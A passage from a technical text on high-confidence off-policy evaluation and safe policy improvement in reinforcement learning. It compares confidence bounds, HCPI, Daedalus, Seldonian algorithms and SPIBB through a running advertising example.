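where t depends on δ and n and is 1.646 for 1,000 trajectories. In the example this gives 0.322, so the candidate passes easily. A typical log of only 230 trajectories would be enough. However, such a log contains about seven weighted returns of 4.5 or 9, and these supply almost half of the estimate, so the normal approximation is questionable at that size.

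The *bootstrap* estimates the distribution of X̄ from the log itself. Thomas and colleagues use a version called the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa):

1. Draw n trajectories from the log at random, with replacement, and compute their average weighted return.
2. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the averages.
3. A simple bootstrap would use the 100th lowest average as the 95 percent lower bound. BCa moves this position to correct for bias and for skewness, which it measures by leaving out each trajectory in turn.

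In the example, skewness moves the position from the 100th to about the 131st lowest average, which gives a bound of about 0.33. BCa is therefore slightly less cautious than the t-test here.

To measure the error rates, Thomas drew samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail like that of weighted returns. The true mean was 100, and he repeated the test a million times for sample sizes from 5 to 2,000. The exact bounds never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's bound exceeded it less than 5 percent of the time in small samples, and its error rate approached 5 percent as the samples grew. BCa's error rate was above 5 percent but close to it for most sample sizes. Thomas and colleagues ran a similar test with 100,000 repetitions and described BCa's error rate as staying around 5 percent.

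The t-test is cautious here because a sample with unusually many large values has both a high mean and a high variance, so the margin widens when the estimate is too high. Thomas and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed, and that in some cases the t-test's error rate can exceed its limit. They defend BCa by noting that researchers routinely use it in high-risk fields such as medicine. This is weak support for using it with importance weights, whose tails can be far longer than those of ordinary medical data. The gamma distribution in the test also has a fairly mild tail, and trajectories like those in Mountain Car would be a harder test.

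### When rare trajectories are missing

No statistic computed from the log can directly reveal a rare trajectory missing from it. With ordinary importance sampling and non-negative returns, a missing trajectory usually makes the bound too low. For example, if nobody in a log of 50 visitors saw B twice, the estimate is typically 0.21 instead of 0.38. An approximate bound will be lower still, so the firm wrongly keeps its current policy but does not adopt a bad one.

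This protection depends on the scale of the returns. If the firm subtracted 1 from every return, the candidate's performance would be −0.62 and the current policy's −0.74. Trajectories with large weights would then contribute large negative amounts, so their absence from the log would make the candidate look better than it is. In the same log of 50 visitors, the estimate would typically be −0.46, which is too high by 0.16, even though the policies and visitors are unchanged.

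In preliminary experiments for *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) found that bootstrap bounds from unscaled returns were overconfident, so they rescaled all returns to start at zero. Doubly robust estimates, whose terms can be strongly negative, and per-decision estimates with negative rewards carry the same risk, so the t-test is no longer cautious by default when used with them.

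Weighted (self-normalised) importance sampling lacks this protection even when returns are non-negative. In the earlier example with an advertisement C that nobody clicks, a log of 100 visitors usually contained no display of C. The weighted estimate was then typically 0.26, although the candidate's true performance was 0.13. An approximate 95 percent lower bound from such a log is about 0.19, still well above the true value. The bootstrap cannot correct this, because resampling a log that has no display of C cannot produce one.

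Thomas found the same effect in his mazes when the candidate was worse than the behaviour policy. BCa with a weighted per-decision estimator had the tightest bounds, but with few trajectories its error rate was far above 5 percent. He argues that this is acceptable for policy improvement, because the bound is still a reasonable lower bound on the behaviour policy's performance. To check this, he counted how often the bound exceeded the performance of both policies, and found that the rate remained reasonable.

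The argument works in the example with C, where the bound of 0.19 is below the baseline of 0.26. It fails if the baseline is lower than the performance of the best behaviour policy. If the baseline were a contractual minimum of 0.18, the candidate would pass the test with its bound of 0.19, although its true performance is 0.13. A firm that uses a weighted estimator should therefore set the baseline no lower than the performance of its best behaviour policy.

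### Bounds based on betting

In the running example, most of the gap between 0.207 and 0.322 comes from the choice of inequality. A *betting-based* bound is also exact but is much closer to the t-test's, so an exact guarantee doesn't always require much more data.

To test the candidate against the baseline of 0.26, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and chooses a bet size λ before looking at the test data. For each trajectory, the analyst multiplies the stake by

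1 + λ × (X − 0.26).

With λ = 0.2, a weighted return of 0 multiplies the stake by 0.948, and one of 9 multiplies it by 2.748. The candidate passes if the final stake is at least 1/δ = 20. The test limits the error rate for the following reasons:

1. If the candidate's true performance is below 0.26, the expected value of X is too, so each factor has an expected value of at most 1.
2. The trajectories are independent, so the expected value of their product is also at most 1.
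3. The stake cannot be negative as long as λ is at most 1/0.26. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1/20.

The proof uses neither a normal approximation nor an upper limit on X. It also holds when overlap is missing, because missing overlap can only lower the expected value of X. To get a lower bound instead of a verdict, the analyst repeats the calculation with other values in place of 0.26 and finds the highest one that the candidate still beats. A version of the method also lets the analyst repeat the test as more data arrives.

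For a typical log of the running example, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Guarantee | Bound with 1,000 trajectories | Trajectories needed to reach 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Exact | 0.032 | 8,400 |
| Anderson | Exact | 0.181 | 6,600 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Exact | 0.207 | 1,680 |
| Truncated, one twentieth set aside | Exact | 0.222 | 1,760 |
| Betting, best fixed bet | Exact | 0.305 | 310 |
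| Student's t | Approximate | 0.322 | 230 |

The figures for betting are somewhat optimistic because the best λ depends on the unknown distribution of the returns. The analyst can estimate λ from the training data, and the estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. For the test against 0.26, the best λ is about 0.21. A λ of 0.1 would need about 400 trajectories and a λ of 0.4 about 630, both far fewer than the 1,680 for the empirical Bernstein bound. Betting does well here because the stake is multiplied by the same few large weighted returns that widen the other margins. If the log contains none of these returns, betting cannot approve the candidate either.

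### Exact bounds for weighted estimates

Exact bounds for weighted importance sampling are harder to derive because every term depends on the sum of all the weights. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, do so for one-step decisions. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for any x of at least 2,

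ρ(π) ≥ B × (weighted estimate − ε) − √(x/(2n)).

For δ = 0.05, x is 3.69. The margin ε accounts for variation caused by the weights, and the last term accounts for chance variation in which situations the log contains. The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for bias. It is close to 1 when the two policies are similar and falls as they diverge, because the sum of the weights then becomes less stable. If either part of the formula is negative, it counts as zero.

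To compute ε and B, the analyst keeps the logged situations, draws new actions from the behaviour policy many times, and recalculates the weights. This requires knowing the behaviour policy but not the rewards. The method does not extend easily to longer trajectories because a different first action could change the later states, and the analyst would need a model to simulate them.

The theorem requires that, in every situation, exactly one action has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. This suits classification, where one label is correct, but not advertising, where a visitor may click on either advertisement or neither. The published version corrects an error in the original proof of the bias term, but the experimental results did not change.

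In a simulation with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655, Kuzborskij and colleagues compared their bound with three others that hold for finite samples. Theirs was considerably tighter for δ of 0.1 or less. None of the four exceeded the true value in any of the 100 repetitions at each δ, so all were more cautious than necessary.

They then used the bounds to choose among three policies, one of which was nearly perfect. With 5,000 synthetic records, using their bound resulted in the best policy being chosen in every trial, with an average reward of 1.000. Using a bound that limits the weights by adding a small constant to the behaviour policy's probabilities gave an average reward of 0.710. A simpler bound for the weighted estimate, based on Chebyshev's inequality, was never high enough to use.

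The method's average reward was 0.90 or 0.91 on each of eight real datasets. But on two of them, every confidence interval was uninformative at δ = 0.01, so δ was raised to 0.05. Raising δ after seeing the intervals is reasonable when comparing methods, but it would break the guarantee in a real safety test.

### Empirical likelihood and CoinDICE

*Empirical likelihood* gives each logged record an adjustable share of the total. The lower bound is the lowest estimate from any set of shares that is not too implausible given the log and makes the mean weight 1, as it should be. The method does not assume a normal distribution, but its coverage reaches 1 − δ only as the log grows without limit.

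In the simulation by Kuzborskij and colleagues, this bound was very close to the true value on average, but it varied a lot between logs, and for small δ it exceeded the true value more often than allowed. When they used it to choose policies on the real datasets, average rewards ranged from 0.21 to 0.71. So a bound that is tight on average can be a poor basis for a decision when the user asks for high confidence.

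CoinDICE applies empirical likelihood to trajectories with many steps. Like marginalised importance sampling, it uses ratios for the current state and action, so the weights do not grow exponentially with the number of steps. But the analyst has to choose classes of functions that can represent both the ratios and the value function. If they cannot, more data will make the interval narrower but may not make it correct.

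### Bounds from the value function

Another approach avoids importance weights altogether. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, use single steps of logged data, like fitted Q-evaluation, and do not need the behaviour policy's probabilities. For any proposed value function Q, they compute its error at each logged step:

error = r + γ × (average of Q in the next state under the candidate) − Q(s, a).

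For the true value function, this error averages zero for every state and action, but a single error can be large because rewards vary by chance. On the last visit in the running example, the true value of showing B is 0.25. The error is 0.25 if the visitor clicks and −0.25 if not, so the squared error is always 0.0625 even though the value is correct. An analyst who only minimised squared errors could therefore choose the wrong function.

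The *kernel Bellman loss* avoids this by multiplying errors from pairs of logged steps:

loss = (1/n²) × Σ errorᵢ × K(i, j) × errorⱼ, summed over all pairs i and j.

K is larger for pairs with similar states and actions. If Q is right, the errors from two different visitors are independent and their product averages zero. The terms that pair a step with itself do not, but they matter less as n grows. If Q is wrong, similar steps tend to have errors in the same direction, and the loss stays above zero. The lower bound then takes three steps:

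1. Choose a class of functions that contains the true value function.
2. Calculate a limit that the true function's loss will exceed with probability at most δ.
3. Among all functions in the class with a loss below this limit, find the one that predicts the lowest performance for the candidate.

With high probability, the true function is among those considered, so the lowest prediction is a valid lower bound after allowing a small extra margin for the choice of starting states. The limit on the loss grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 for γ = 0.95. This factor is large, but much smaller than the exponential growth of importance weights over many steps.

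On two simulated control tasks, usually with 20 episodes of 50 or 100 steps, the intervals contained the true value and narrowed with more data. Changing the randomness of the behaviour policy made little difference. Using fewer features to describe the value function also narrowed the intervals, but Feng and colleagues note that this raises the risk of excluding the true function.

That risk is serious in a safety test because a poor choice of class can make the estimate look more precise. In the extreme case, a class that ignores which advertisement the system shows gives every policy the same value, so a bad candidate looks as good as the current policy. A large enough log would reveal the problem because no function in the class would meet the limit on the loss, but a smaller log might not.

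The method can also check an existing value function, such as one from fitted Q-evaluation. If the function's loss is above the limit, the analyst can reject the function or compute the smallest correction that brings the loss within the limit. The analyst can then detect some of the bias in fitted Q-evaluation that would otherwise be hidden, again if the class of possible corrections is large enough.

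### Bootstrapping with learned models

Model-based bounds rely on assumptions about the environment instead of the value function. Hanna and colleagues use the bootstrap: they resample the log with replacement, build a model from the new log, simulate the candidate policy in that model and record its average return. After 2,000 repetitions, the 100th lowest result is the approximate 95 percent lower bound. A second version uses a single model, only to reduce the variance of a weighted doubly robust estimate.

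On Mountain Car and on a task in which a point moves around cliffs, both versions generally needed less data than bootstrapped importance sampling to approach the true value. Their error rates were near or below 5 percent, except with very few trajectories. When the model used on the cliff task could not represent the true movement, the first version settled on a bound that was too low, and more data did not help. The second version's bound was looser than that of weighted importance sampling alone until the log was large.

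In this case the wrong model made the bound too cautious, but another could make it too high. The bootstrap measures only how much results vary between resampled logs, so it can miss a mistake that all the models share. Hanna and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting bias, but it depends on the largest possible return and is usually too loose to subtract from the bound. They suggest testing the model on held-out data, with more weight on the steps the candidate would take often.

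They recommend exact bounds with importance sampling when safety must be guaranteed and the firm has enough data. If model errors are likely to be large, they consider bootstrapped ordinary or per-decision importance sampling the safest approximate method. The fully model-based version may be best if the behaviour policy is unknown, as with doctors' decisions. This version also helps when the candidate policy is deterministic, because importance sampling gives a whole trajectory zero weight if even one logged action differs from the candidate's choice.

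## Training a candidate and testing it once

A lower confidence bound is valid for a policy that the analyst chose without looking at the data used to compute the bound. Training on the same data violates this condition because it searches for the policy that looks best on that data. Thomas considers finding the policy with the highest lower bound on the whole log and adopting it if that bound is at least ρ−. In his preliminary experiments, this method approved bad policies far more often than δ allows. HCPI instead trains on one part of the log and tests a single policy on the rest.

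### The multiple-comparisons problem

With δ = 0.05, a safety test approves a bad policy at most 5 percent of the time. If an analyst tests two bad policies and adopts either one that passes, the error rate can reach 10 percent. With 20 bad policies and independent tests that each err 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Tests on the same log are not independent, so the exact figure will differ. But a training algorithm may compare thousands of policies, and the highest bound among them is probably due partly to luck.

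The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each one runs at 0.0025, and the t-test then needs about 680 trajectories instead of 230 to approve the candidate in the running example. Thomas points out that scientists often have to accept this larger data requirement, for instance when they want to know which of many symptoms a drug relieves. But a firm needs only one new policy, so it can choose that policy before the test.

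### The steps of HCPI

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Choose one candidate policy using only the training set.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound on the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ−. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

After step 2, the candidate is fixed and the test trajectories are independent of it. If the candidate's true performance is below ρ−, the bound can reach ρ− only by exceeding that performance, which happens with probability at most δ. If its true performance is at least ρ−, returning it is not an error. This holds for every candidate that training could produce, so the whole procedure has an error rate of at most δ.

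The argument does not depend on how the analyst trains the candidate. The analyst could use a poor value function or even guess, and the error rate would still be at most δ. Poor training only leads to more refusals or smaller improvements.

The guarantee covers one use of the test set. If a candidate fails and the analyst tests another on the same data, the test set has been used twice, and the first result may have influenced the second candidate. Switching to a different bound after a failure causes the same problem. A firm that wants a second attempt needs new test data, unless it planned for several tests before running the first.

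Using one-fifth of the data for training is a practical compromise, since more data for training leaves less for the test. Suppose the firm in the running example has 500 trajectories, so 100 go to training and 400 to the test. With ordinary importance sampling and the t-test, the candidate's bound is typically 0.288, well above the baseline of 0.26. An even split would leave only 250 trajectories for the test, and the bound would be 0.264, so the candidate would barely pass.

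### Why the best policy may fail the test

Any model-free learner can produce the candidate. Thomas mentions fitted Q-iteration and least-squares policy iteration, which learn the value of each action and favour the one with the highest value. In the running example, such an algorithm should learn to show B every time. This is the best possible policy, with a performance of 0.50, but its bound on 400 test trajectories is typically 0.251, so it fails the test.

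This is because a visitor who saw A even once now has a weight of zero. Only about 16 of the 400 test visitors saw B twice. Each has a weight of 25, and the whole estimate depends on how often those visitors clicked.

A *mixed policy* moves only part of the way from the current policy π₀ to a new policy π:

μ(a|s) = α × π(a|s) + (1 − α) × π₀(a|s),

where α is between 0 and 1. The current policy shows B with probability 0.2. A half-and-half mixture with "always B" therefore shows B with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is the candidate used in the running example so far. For 400 test trajectories, the options compare as follows:

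| α | Probability of showing B | Performance | Typical lower bound | Result against 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.234 | Fails |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.273 | Passes |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.288 | Passes |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.281 | Passes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.251 | Fails |

The bound rises at first because performance improves, then falls because the weights become more extreme. Real logs vary around these typical values, so the half-and-half mixture would pass in roughly 73 percent of logs and "always B" in about 45 percent.

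### An objective that predicts the test result

Thomas and colleagues therefore choose the candidate with an objective that takes the coming test into account. For each policy, they use the training set to predict the lower bound that the test set will give. The policy's score is then:

- its estimated performance, if the predicted bound is at least ρ−
- the predicted bound itself, if it is below ρ−.

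The search looks for the policy with the highest estimated performance among those likely to pass the test. If it finds none, it returns the one that comes closest to passing. It estimates performance with weighted importance sampling, which has lower variance than ordinary importance sampling. The estimate is biased, but this cannot affect the guarantee because the final test doesn't use it.

For the t-test, the prediction uses the mean and variance of the training set but the number of trajectories in the test set. For the half-and-half mixture, a bound computed with the training set's own size, 100, would typically be 0.195, which would make the mixture look very unlikely to pass. Using the test set's size, 400, gives the relevant figure, 0.288. For the bootstrap, each resample contains as many trajectories as the test set will.

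Thomas and colleagues maximise the score with CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser that tries batches of policies and moves towards the better ones. This is slow, particularly with the bootstrap, which needs 2,000 resamples for every policy tried. They call the heavy computation one of the method's main drawbacks.

Another weakness of the objective is that once the predicted bound reaches ρ−, it rewards higher estimated performance over a safer margin, so the search tends to choose a policy that only just passes. If the training set gave perfect predictions in the running example, the search would choose a policy that shows B about 95 percent of the time. The typical bound would be 0.261, and the candidate would fail in about half of all logs. A firm that cares more about getting some improvement approved could maximise the predicted bound instead. It would then show B about 63 percent of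 the time, for a performance of 0.39 and a typical bound of 0.289.

### Choosing the mixture by cross-validation

A small training set can also give badly wrong predictions. Among 100 training visitors, about four saw B twice, and they would be expected to click on four of their eight advertisements. Suppose they click on six instead, with two visitors clicking twice and two clicking once. The predicted bound for "always B" is then 0.43, well above the baseline, although the test will typically give 0.251. The search has *overfitted*, which means its result depends on chance features of the training data.

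Thomas and colleagues reduce overfitting by searching only among mixtures with the current policy. If the current policy gives an action a probability of 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture can give it any probability from 0.2 to 0.7. A small α leaves little room for overfitting but also limits the possible improvement. They choose α by *k-fold cross-validation* within the training set:

1. Divide the training trajectories into k parts of about equal size. They use 20 parts, or half the number of trajectories if that is smaller.
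2. For a given α, leave out one part and find the mixture with the highest score on the others.
3. Compute that mixture's score on the part left out.
4. Repeat this for every part and average the scores.
5. Choose the α with the highest average, then search for the best mixture on the whole training set.

With 100 training trajectories, each part contains five, and about 80% of the parts will include nobody who saw B twice. On those parts "always B" gives every visitor a weight of zero, so its predicted bound and score are also zero. Cross-validation therefore moves the search towards a mixture. But with so few trajectories in each part, the scores are very noisy, and the chosen α may be far from the best one. The firm may miss an improvement as a result, but the error rate doesn't change because none of these steps uses the test set.

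### Results on Mountain Car

Thomas and colleagues ran the single test on Mountain Car with logs of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories, 100 times each, without cross-validation. They used three bounds: the exact truncated bound, the t-test and the BCa bootstrap.

Cross-validation reduced the number of trajectories the exact version needed to produce improvements from 900 to 400. The t-test needed less data than the exact bound, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 200 trajectories, the policies from both approximate versions had an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. All three versions reached an optimal policy with 5,000 trajectories.

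The saving from cross-validation comes entirely from choosing a better candidate, since the bound and the limit on errors stayed the same. Thomas and colleagues also found that cross-validation helped most when data were scarce. Using it after the first improvement took much more computing time and made little difference.

### Repeating the procedure

A policy that is too different from the current one to pass now may pass once the firm has data from an intermediate policy. Suppose the firm adopts the half-and-half mixture and collects another 400 test trajectories with it. A visitor who sees B twice now has a weight of (1/0.6)² = 2.8 for "always B", instead of 25. The typical bound for "always B" rises to 0.427, so that policy passes even if the firm raises the baseline to the mixture's true performance of 0.38.

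Thomas and colleagues automate this in an algorithm called Daedalus. It keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the initial one, and repeats these steps:

1. Collect a batch of trajectories with the listed policy that has the highest estimated performance.
2. Add one fifth of the batch to the training set and the rest to the test set.
3. Run HCPI on the two sets.
4. If the new policy passes and its estimated performance is higher than that of every listed policy, add it to the list and empty the test set.

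In the experiments, the baseline ρ− stayed at the estimated performance of the initial policy. The test therefore limits the risk of falling below the initial policy, but comparisons with later policies rely only on an estimate. To make each new policy safe relative to the last one, a user has to raise ρ− after every policy change.

After 200 trajectories on Mountain Car, the repeated procedure with the approximate bounds reached an average return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single test on the same amount of data. Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to collecting data from increasingly good policies, which gives tighter bounds for even better ones.

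No instability was observed as the policies became nearly deterministic. But a log from a fully deterministic policy cannot be used to show that any other policy is better, so a firm that wants to keep improving its policy should not let it become fully deterministic. Mixing in the initial policy preserves some randomness.

### Reusing the test data

The results above come from a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test set. Its tests use more data in each round, but they are not strictly valid, because old test data indirectly influence later candidates and are then used to test them. Daedalus2 also uses the test data to estimate which approved policy is best, which adds a smaller dependence on those data.

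Thomas and colleagues accept this because they expect the exact bound to be conservative enough to far outweigh the resulting bias. That is plausible for the exact bound but less convincing for the t-test and the bootstrap, which are less conservative. With the exact bound, Daedalus2 is still safe up to the first change of policy, because the initial policy has collected all the data until then.

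### The error rate over many rounds

Even with valid tests, errors accumulate over the rounds. For the original Daedalus, Thomas and colleagues state that the probability of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most min{1, 2δ}. This is correct for two rounds but not in general, and is probably a misprint. The union bound, which adds up the error probabilities and needs no independence, gives

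min{1, kδ}.

With δ = 0.05 and 20 rounds, the printed formula gives 10 percent, while the union bound gives 100 percent and so guarantees nothing. If the 20 tests used separate data and each approved a bad policy 5 percent of the time, the actual chance of approving at least one bad policy would be 64 percent.

A firm that wants a limit of 5 percent for the whole series has to divide it among the rounds. It could allow 0.25 percent in each of 20 rounds, or more in the early rounds if it expects the largest gains there. Every test the firm runs counts toward the limit, including those that end in refusal.

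The error rates below 0.6 percent that Daedalus2 had on Mountain Car are probably the share of tests that approved a bad policy. The experiment had 100 runs for each version, so any nonzero share of runs would be at least 1 percent. Each run covered 900 trajectories in batches of 50, or 18 tests, so an error rate of 0.6 percent per test would mean that up to about 10 percent of runs contained an error. The result supports the claim that each test stays well within its 5 percent limit, but it is much weaker evidence that a long series of tests does.

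### Using a better estimator in the test

The estimator also affects which candidates can pass. With the t-test and 400 trajectories, the typical lower bounds in the running example are:

| Estimator | Half-and-half mixture | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.288 | 0.251 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.309 | 0.333 |
| Doubly robust, exact value function | 0.330 | 0.387 |

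The mixture has a higher bound than "always B" with ordinary importance sampling, but a lower one with either of the other two estimators. The search for a candidate should therefore use the same estimator as the test. Otherwise, it may reject a policy that would have passed.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* compares per-decision importance sampling with the doubly robust estimator in a similar experiment on Mountain Car, using data from a policy that chose actions at random. For each of four ways of splitting the data, the procedure trained a policy on one part and mixed it with the random policy in ten proportions. It then used the other part to compute a lower bound on each mixture's value, by subtracting C standard errors from the estimate. The procedure returned the policy with the highest of the 40 bounds, or kept the random policy if no bound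 was above the random policy's value. The training used a model of the environment, but the importance sampling test did not.

The doubly robust estimator led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, mainly because importance sampling rarely accepted policies that were very different from the random one. However, most of the trained policies were good, so any method that accepted more of them would have looked better. Both estimators did best with no safety margin (C = 0).

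The paper therefore repeats the experiment with training reversed to produce policies worse than the random one. With 5,000 trajectories and the same C, the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling. This makes the comparison much more convincing, although it covers only one task. The procedure does not provide a guarantee at a stated δ, because it picks the best of 40 bounds without a final test on separate data. A firm could keep the doubly robust estimator and add that test.

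### Testing several candidates with a correction

Committing to one candidate can waste a good log if the analyst picks one that is slightly too bold. Sawarni and colleagues instead test several policies, from bold to cautious, and correct for the number of tests. Their method applies to a single choice between two treatments, and obtains the cautious versions by letting a policy abstain:

1. On one half of the training data, find the policy with the highest estimated value, as well as all the policies whose value is too close to tell apart from it.
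2. Change each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
3. On the other half, choose the abstaining policy with the highest value. An abstention counts as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus.
4. Replace each abstention with the baseline's decision.
5. Test the difference between this policy and the baseline on the test set.

A larger bonus makes the policy abstain more often. The method tries five bonuses from 0 to 0.2 in increasing order and returns the first policy that passes. Since there are five tests, each runs at δ/5.

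Abstaining helps because people whose treatment stays the same add nothing to the difference between the policies, so they add no noise. Suppose a trial assigned two treatments at random and the baseline gives everyone the old one. For 30 percent of patients, the new treatment raises the success rate from 0.25 to 0.55. For the others, the success rate is 0.40 with either treatment. Giving everyone the new treatment raises the average by 0.09, and so does giving it only to the 30 percent who benefit. With 400 test records, the typical lower bound on the gain is −0.014 for the first policy and 0.033 for the second. The second policy would still pass at δ/5, with a bound of 0.010.

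Each simulated person had five random features, two of which determined whether treatment helped. Sawarni and colleagues varied the noise, the gap between the baseline and the best policy, and the number of records (200 to 5,000). Their comparison included two versions of HCPI, one using a t-test and the other a truncated bound.

The abstention method improved most often with 1,000 or more records, but the plain procedure, which tests only the policy with the highest estimated value, did best with 500 or fewer. The correction for five tests may explain part of this pattern, since it widens the margin by about 41 percent, which makes an improvement much harder to confirm in a small sample. The results are less informative about long trajectories, because each person received only one decision and no treatment had a probability below 0.1, so the importance weights could not exceed 10. The tests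 also use a normal approximation, so the method is semi-safe.

### Testing in a fixed order

An analyst who can order the candidates before looking at the test data can test several without dividing δ. The analyst starts with the candidate most likely to pass, tests each one at the full δ, stops at the first failure and returns the last policy that passed. The procedure can return a bad policy only if it approves the first bad policy in the order. That requires an error in one particular test, which has probability at most δ.

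In the running example, the firm could test mixtures with α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, in that order. With 400 test trajectories, the first three typically pass and the fourth fails, so the firm adopts the third, which has a performance of 0.44. Dividing δ by four would lower the typical bounds to between 0.16 and 0.256, and all four candidates would fail.

A mixture with α = 0.1 performs at 0.284, but its typical lower bound is 0.253. A procedure that starts there would stop at once, even though mixtures with larger α would pass. Testing the gain over the current policy directly avoids this, because the margin is smaller when the policy changes less. The typical lower bound on the gain for α = 0.1 is then 0.012, so the procedure can continue.

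*Certified Safety Curation* applies this fixed-order test to the choice of training data. It ranks recorded trajectories by a learned safety score to find how far down the ranking a training set can go before too many of its trajectories are unsafe. The method labels 200 randomly chosen trajectories as safe or unsafe and tests score thresholds from strict to lenient. With probability at least 0.9, it either certifies no threshold or certifies one at which at most 25 percent of the selected trajectories are unsafe. It certified a selection on four of 15 benchmark tasks.

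This certificate applies to the training data, so it cannot replace HCPI's test of the policy. On a simulated swimming task, only 14.5 percent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy trained to imitate them had an average cost of 59, almost three times the limit of 20.

The experiments also show that certificates can be unreliable when they are rare. On one task, the procedure issued a certificate in less than 1 percent of repeated samples, and all of those certificates were wrong, yet the overall error rate was still far below the 10 percent limit. The paper suggests dividing δ by the probability of certification to bound the share of certificates that are wrong. The same calculation applies to HCPI. With δ = 0.05, at most 10 percent of the returned policies are bad if the algorithm returns a policy half the time, but all of them could be bad if it returns one only 5 percent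 of the time.

### Adding other requirements

The same split between training and testing works for requirements other than average return. *Seldonian* algorithms, introduced in 2019, let the user set several requirements, each with its own limit on the probability of violating it. The algorithm returns a candidate only if it passes a separate test for every requirement. In one demonstration, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes while limiting the risk of dangerously low blood sugar.

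When one candidate must meet several requirements, each can be tested at level δ without a Bonferroni correction, because the algorithm returns the candidate only if it passes every test. A candidate that violates a requirement passes the test for that requirement with probability at most δ, and the other tests can only make approval less likely.

Requiring a candidate to pass more than one test leads to more refusals. If a good candidate has a 73 percent chance of passing each of two independent tests, it passes both only 53 percent of the time. A hospital could use a second test to require that a new treatment policy not harm frail patients, even if it improves the average outcome. But the log may contain few such patients, in which case the test for that group would determine how much data the hospital needs.

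## Improving by staying close to the baseline

An analyst can restrict training so that the new policy departs from the current one only where the log contains enough evidence, instead of relying on a final test as HCPI does. This approach can use the whole log and needs no importance weights, which makes long trajectories much less of a problem. However, the recorded states must contain everything relevant to the future, and the published guarantees are informative only for enormous logs.

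### Worst-case performance and worst-case gain

SPIBB grew out of model-based methods that choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across all models of the environment that fit the log. Suppose we estimate from a small log of single visits that the click rate is between 0.17 and 0.23 for advertisement A and between 0.1 and 0.6 for B. The chosen policy always shows A, because A's click rate is at least 0.17, while B's could be as low as 0.1. If the true rates are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, its click rate is 0.2, which is lower than the current policy's 0.26.

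*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* avoids this by maximising the worst-case gain over the baseline policy π₀:

max over π of the minimum over plausible models M of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π₀, M)].

In the example, a policy that shows B with probability p gains (p − 0.2) × (B's rate − A's rate) over the current policy. The second factor could be positive or negative, so any change might lose clicks. The best choice is to keep the current policy, p = 0.2, until the log shows which advertisement is better.

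Exact solutions are impractical for larger problems. Laroche and colleagues object that the paper's approximate algorithm assumes no error in the transition probabilities under the baseline. They also report that its safety test failed every time in their experiments. SPIBB therefore replaces the search over worst cases with a rule based on counts.

### The SPIBB rule

The analyst chooses a threshold N∧ and calls a state-action pair *rare* if the log contains it fewer than N∧ times. Training then has four steps:

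1. Estimate the value of every action in every state under the present policy, starting with the baseline.
2. Give each rare action exactly its baseline probability.
3. Give all the remaining probability in that state to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.
4. Repeat until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate one update with four actions, of which the first and fourth are rare:

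| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rare) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 (rare) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Actions 2 and 3 have a combined baseline probability of 0.7, and the new policy gives all of it to action 3. Action 4 has the highest estimated value but keeps its baseline probability of 0.2, because that estimate may be due to one or two lucky outcomes. The average estimated value rises from 2.6 to 3.0.

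The relaxed rule only forbids raising the probability of a rare action. The new policy can therefore drop action 1, which raises the average to 3.2. However, action 1 may look bad only because of one unlucky outcome. The safety proof also does not cover the relaxed rule.

### The model-free form

Instead of planning with estimated transition probabilities, the model-free version of SPIBB fits an action-value function Q to single logged steps, each with a reward r and a next state s′. The target for each step is

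r + γ × [Σ π₀(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′) over the rare actions + (total baseline probability of the other actions) × (their highest Q)].

If the next state is the one in the table, the rare actions contribute 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.9 and the others contribute 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so the target is r + 3.0γ. Ordinary Q-learning would use the highest value and get r + 4γ, so an estimate for action 4 that is too high by chance would also raise the values of earlier states. The SPIBB target gives that estimate a weight of only 0.2, the baseline's probability of taking action 4.

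Laroche and colleagues prove that in a finite environment these targets have exactly one solution, which equals the action values of the policy from the model-based version. This holds because averaging the targets over all logged steps from one state-action pair gives the same result as using the observed frequencies of the next states. The theorem no longer applies when a neural network replaces the table of values, so the two versions differ in practice.

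### How much data the guarantee requires

If V is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, the strict rule has this guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √(2L/N∧) − estimated gain, where L = ln(2|S||A| × 2^|S| / δ).

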